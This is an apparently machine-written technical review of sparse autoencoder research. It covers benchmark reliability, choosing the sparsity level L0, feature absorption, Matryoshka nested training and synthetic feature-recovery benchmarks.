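Methods with almost the same reconstruction curve can also score differently on these tests. At an L0 between 100 and 200, most methods recovered about the same share of the loss, but Matryoshka tended to do best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing and the two tests that switch latents off. Its advantage often disappeared above 200. P-annealing consistently had less absorption than gated autoencoders, even though it recovered less of the loss. L1 autoencoders had the worst reconstruction curve, but those with an L0 above 200 were the best at detecting a concept with a single latent.

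The noisier the tests are, the less weight these differences deserve. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the tests on one released Gemma Scope autoencoder with five different random seeds. He used the spread in the results to calculate how far apart two scores from single runs must be for the difference to be reliable.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
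|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing with 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two tests had a worse problem than noise, because their scores fell as training continued when 500 latents were switched off. This would imply that training makes an autoencoder worse. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use either test, which removes two of the five results in Matryoshka's favour. The audit did not cover the absorption test, so Matryoshka's lower absorption is unaffected.

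Small changes to a training method are even harder to judge. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka autoencoders from three seeds each and scored them on 34 measures. Only seven measures showed differences between the four variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, including sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best for each seed. If a new penalty beats an old one on such a measure in a single run, the seed may be the reason.

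## Whether there is a correct sparsity level

*Sparse but Wrong* argues that a given set of activations has a correct L0, and that below it, training lowers the reconstruction error by learning the wrong latents. The paper disputes two assumptions behind comparing methods by their sparsity–reconstruction curves: that every sufficiently low L0 gives sound latents, and that a lower error at equal L0 means a better dictionary.

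### Lower error from the wrong latents

The argument starts from the toy model described earlier, which has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. Randomly chosen correlations make some pairs of features occur together more often than chance and others less often. Because the researchers chose the features, they could build the correct dictionary by hand, using the feature directions as encoder and decoder weights.

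They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with three budgets.

| L0 | What the autoencoder learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes several features, and those for the most common features are worst |
| 11 | Each latent matches one feature |
| 18 | Many latents match a feature, and others mix several |

At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. The dictionary's error is higher because it must omit about six of the eleven features active on a typical input and cannot recover part of them by mixing features.

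A researcher who compared the two at an L0 of 5 would therefore reject the correct dictionary. The trained autoencoder also had the lower error at an L0 of 1, where its latents barely resembled any feature. The comparison is misleading only below the true L0, but nobody knows the true L0 for a language model.

### Why a small budget mixes features

*Sparse but Wrong* also proves that this happens beyond one toy model. The theorem covers any number of perpendicular features of length one, with one latent per feature. It assumes that the encoder and decoder share their weights, that there are no biases, and that TopK keeps K latents. If some inputs have more than K active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the squared error, so gradient descent moves away from it.

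The proof looks at inputs that contain features i and j with strengths m_i and m_j, where latent i is active but latent j misses the cut. Call this event A. Now turn latent i slightly towards feature j, so that its direction is (f_i + εf_j)/√(1 + ε²). The error from these two features changes from m_j² to

$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2} \approx m_j^2 - 2\varepsilon\,m_i m_j$$

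On all other inputs the error rises by an amount of order ε², which is much smaller when ε is small. The slope of the expected error at the correct dictionary is therefore

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A] < 0$$

With m_i = 1, m_j = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the error on an input of type A falls from 0.64 to 0.49. On an input with only feature i, it rises from 0 to 0.01.

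An experiment with five features confirmed that training can move an autoencoder away from the correct dictionary. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The autoencoder started from the correct dictionary with an L0 of 1.8. When feature 0 was correlated with the other four features, each of their latents gained a component of feature 0 with the same sign as the correlation. The latents did not mix features when there was no correlation.

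The theorem does not fully explain this pattern, since it predicts a positive component for any two features that ever compete for a place, correlated or not. The difference is probably due to the decoder bias, which the theorem does not include. Suppose features A and B are each present with strength 1 on half of a set of inputs, and the budget has no room for B's latent on any input in the set. The bias can then supply B's average, 0.5.

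| Share of inputs with B when A is present | Average error along B when A is present | Best change to A's latent |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.2 too low | Add some of B |
| 50% | 0 | None |
| 30% | 0.2 too high | Subtract some of B |

Negative mixing may be the more common problem, because most concepts in language rarely occur together. The paper's example is a latent for French poetry with a negative component of "Harry Potter". Steering a model by adding this latent's direction would also needlessly push the model away from Harry Potter.

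### Finding the correct L0 without knowing the features

Mixing leaves a trace in the decoder. If many latents take on a component of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. *Sparse but Wrong* therefore measures the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the h decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|$$

Suppose two latents for perpendicular features each have a component of 0.3 along the same third feature. Their cosine similarity is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. In the 50-feature toy model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. This remained roughly true when the features had only 40 dimensions, so that their directions overlapped.

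The correct L0 also depends on dictionary size. An autoencoder with only 25 latents should represent the 25 most common features. On average, 7.6 of these are active, and c_dec was lowest when L0 was near 7.6. Even at that L0, the latents still mixed features somewhat, because having too few latents also causes mixing.

The researchers trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on two language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and used sparse probing on more than 100 tasks as an independent check. On Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum, but on layer 5 of Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0. On both models, c_dec rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best at an L0 of about 200.

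If this is right, most published autoencoders are too sparse, since many of those listed on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, have an L0 below 100. It would also cast doubt on the clear differences SAEBench found between methods in that range, because a lower error there may reflect more mixing.

In the toy model, as described earlier, L0 stays near its true value over a wide range of λ, which suggests that JumpReLU autoencoders might find the correct level by themselves. *Sparse but Wrong* does not report this plateau for any other model. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. At higher L0, JumpReLU autoencoders remained much better at probing than BatchTopK ones, perhaps because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold.

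A single L0 may be too high for some latents and too low for others. To check for this, the researchers projected Gemma's activations onto the decoder directions of BatchTopK autoencoders. A latent that mixes many features has sizeable projections, positive and negative, on unrelated inputs. The projections spread widely around zero at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and much less at 200. At 750, most were even closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group had large positive values. The researchers suspect that some latents had become cleaner at this L0 and others more mixed.

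They recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly wrong, especially ones that are too low, because a broad minimum cannot identify an exact optimum. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimize c_dec, which worked well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

Other tests favour different levels. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) looked for latents in Gemma Scope autoencoders that detect a word's first letter. These were most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. The researchers warned against inferring an optimal L0 from this, because results varied between letters. Lowering L0 gave latents with fewer false alarms but more misses. The test used one latent per letter, while the layer 12 probes in *Sparse but Wrong* could combine 16, so the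 best L0 may depend on how many latents a user can read at once.

### Feature absorption

The first-letter latents also showed feature absorption, which setting L0 correctly may not fix. For example, a model might represent both "starts with S" and the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, an autoencoder can add the "starts with S" direction to the latent for "short" and then switch off the "starts with S" latent on that word.

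| Input | Active latents, correct dictionary | Active latents, absorbed dictionary | Squared error, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | "starts with S" | "starts with S" | 0 |
| "short" | "starts with S" and "short" | "short", whose direction now includes "starts with S" | 0 |

Absorption lowers L0 on "short" from 2 to 1 and the reconstruction stays perfect, so any penalty on L0 favours the absorbed dictionary, however small λ is. A fixed budget can favour it too, because absorption frees a place for another latent. The resulting gaps in the general latent are a particular problem for anyone who wants a reliable detector of, say, deception.

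Chanin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for L1. Let δ run from 0 for the correct dictionary to 1 for full absorption. The general latent has encoder weights f₁ − δf₂, and the specific latent has decoder direction f₂ + δf₁. On "short", their activations are 1 − δ and 1. If p₁₁ is the share of inputs with both features and p₁₀ the share with only the general one, the average penalty is

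$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so gradient descent can increase δ steadily until the general latent is off. In the proof, the specific latent's decoder direction can grow to a length of √2. If the penalty accounts for this length, absorption still lowers L1 on "short", but from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1.

The researchers confirmed this with four perpendicular features and four latents. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 1 absorbed feature 0. If the strength of feature 0 varied, absorption was partial, and the latent for feature 0 still fired weakly on some of the inputs where it should have fired fully. Partial absorption also appeared when feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of cases.

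In a Gemma Scope autoencoder with an L0 of 59, one latent responded to most tokens starting with S but not to "short", where a latent for "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active as the general latent usually was, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but didn't have much effect after the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of its direction.

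Chanin and colleagues measured absorption more widely by training a linear classifier for each letter on the model's activations. They counted the tokens that the classifier got right but where all of the letter's main latents were off and one other latent, partly aligned with the classifier, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of tokens the classifier correctly assigns to the letter. It is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. As in SAEBench, the rate was higher for sparser autoencoders and larger dictionaries. The researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including L1, TopK and JumpReLU ones.

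### Nested training

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the reconstruction term so that absorption has a cost. The loss of their Matryoshka autoencoders, which SAEBench included, adds up the errors of nested groups of latents:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

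Here x̂₁:ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the last term is the usual auxiliary loss against dead latents. The Gemma-2-2B experiment used groups of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

Suppose the "starts with S" feature is in the smallest group and the "short" feature is only in the largest. If these are the only two groups, the errors on the word "short" are as follows.

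| Dictionary | Error, small group | Error, all latents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbed | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the general latent switches off, the small group reconstructs neither feature. The general latent therefore has to stay active, and the specific latent only needs to add what is particular to "short".

On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, this made a large difference to absorption.

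| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer with five groups. The absorption result shows that, in a real language model, an autoencoder can have better latents than another with the same L0 despite having higher error, at least for first letters.

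Nested training still requires choosing a sparsity level. *HiPACE* (2026) analyses the case where the smallest group is a single latent that already points along the general feature. When a more specific latent fires, it adds λ to the L0 penalty and lowers the squared error by α², where α is the strength of the specific feature it adds. It fires only if λ is below α², so a penalty that is too strong leaves out specific features. The paper notes that the general latent ends up in the first group only under further assumptions. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also says that nested training does not fully solve the problems of sparse autoencoders.

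### Choosing the shortest description

Absorption is possible because L0 counts active latents regardless of how predictable they are. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes measuring description length instead. Description length is the total number of bits needed to send someone the latent activations and the decoder, from which they can reconstruct the model's activations with an error of at most ε. The best autoencoder is the one that meets this tolerance with the shortest description. The paper calls such autoencoders MDL-SAEs, after the minimum description length principle from statistics.

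Description length, which counts the bits needed to send the decoder as well as the latents, gives a reason not to enlarge the dictionary or lower L0 without limit. By the scaling formula of Gao and colleagues, a TopK autoencoder with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 128 has about the same error as one with 2.4 million latents and an L0 of 32. Identifying the active latents takes about 1,460 bits per input for the first autoencoder and 560 for the second. However, the second decoder is about 19 times as large, so the second autoencoder gives a shorter total description only if there are enough inputs to send.

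Whether this measure also prevents absorption depends on the code. Suppose the general feature is present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. If the sender encodes each latent separately, stating which of the two are active takes 1.10 bits on average with the correct dictionary and 1.01 with the absorbed one. A code that uses the fact that "short" implies "starts with S" needs 0.99 bits for either. The correct dictionary then needs no extra bits for this part of the message, although the sender still has to transmit one more activation value.

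*Sparse but Wrong* objects that description length cannot be used to choose L0 for a dictionary of a given size, because it is only comparable between autoencoders with nearly the same reconstruction error. At a fixed size, changing L0 also changes the error, so setting the allowed error ε in effect sets L0. Description length is therefore more useful for choosing between combinations of size and L0 that reconstruct equally well.

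### Recovery of known features at a larger scale

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who also wrote *Sparse but Wrong*, combine correlation, hierarchy and superposition in one synthetic dataset. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 features active on average. Of these 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature occurs only with its more general parent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the autoencoders 4,096 latents because they assume that a language model also has more features than any dictionary trained on it.

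For each latent, the researchers found the closest true feature and used F1 to measure how well the latent detected it. Matryoshka autoencoders had the highest peak F1, about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well. No method fully recovered the features at any L0 from 15 to 45. By comparison, logistic regression trained on labelled activations reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

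Matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction, but its latents were poor detectors of the true features. The method selects the latent that best matches the input, subtracts its contribution and repeats the process on the remainder. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, the other methods explained less variance, but matching pursuit explained more while its latents got worse. It was apparently using chance overlaps between feature directions to reduce the error.

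As on Gemma, raising L0 reduced misses and increased false alarms. The researchers chose an L0 of 25 for their further experiments because it seemed to suit most methods. This is below the true L0 of 34, as expected for a dictionary with fewer latents than features.

### From toy models to language models

All these synthetic datasets assume that features are fixed directions whose contributions add up. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as a best case. They argue that a method that fails on data satisfying the assumption behind sparse autoencoders is unlikely to work on a language model. The argument is persuasive only if the synthetic data are no harder in other ways. The overlap between features in *SynthSAEBench* is about what the two researchers would expect if Gemma-2-2b had a billion features, but they acknowledge that nobody knows the true number, or how strong the correlations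 and hierarchies should be. If real features overlap less, failure on the benchmark is weaker evidence about language models.

A toy model is more convincing as a counterexample. If the claim that lower error at equal L0 means better latents holds in general, it should hold in the simplest case, but it fails there. The Matryoshka results on Gemma also suggest the claim is false, without assuming known features.

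The toy model has a correct L0 of 11 because the researchers decided what counts as a feature, so it doesn't show that a language model has one correct L0. In a language model, the number of active features depends on how finely one divides its concepts. Chanin and colleagues found an autoencoder with separate latents for words starting with uppercase and lowercase L, and they consider this as acceptable as a single latent for both. If a dictionary had all three, two of them would be active on each such word instead of one. Bussmann and colleagues cite a study in which only a third of the latents in a dictionary of twice the size represented new concepts, while the rest resembled those of the smaller dictionary. Some concepts may not be single directions, a case that *Sparse but Wrong* leaves out.

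The probing results near an L0 of 200 do not depend on any of this. At the few layers tested, sparser BatchTopK autoencoders were worse at detecting known concepts. Mixed features are a plausible explanation, and the rise in decoder similarity at low L0 supports it, but nobody can check it directly because there is no list of the model's true features to compare with the latents.
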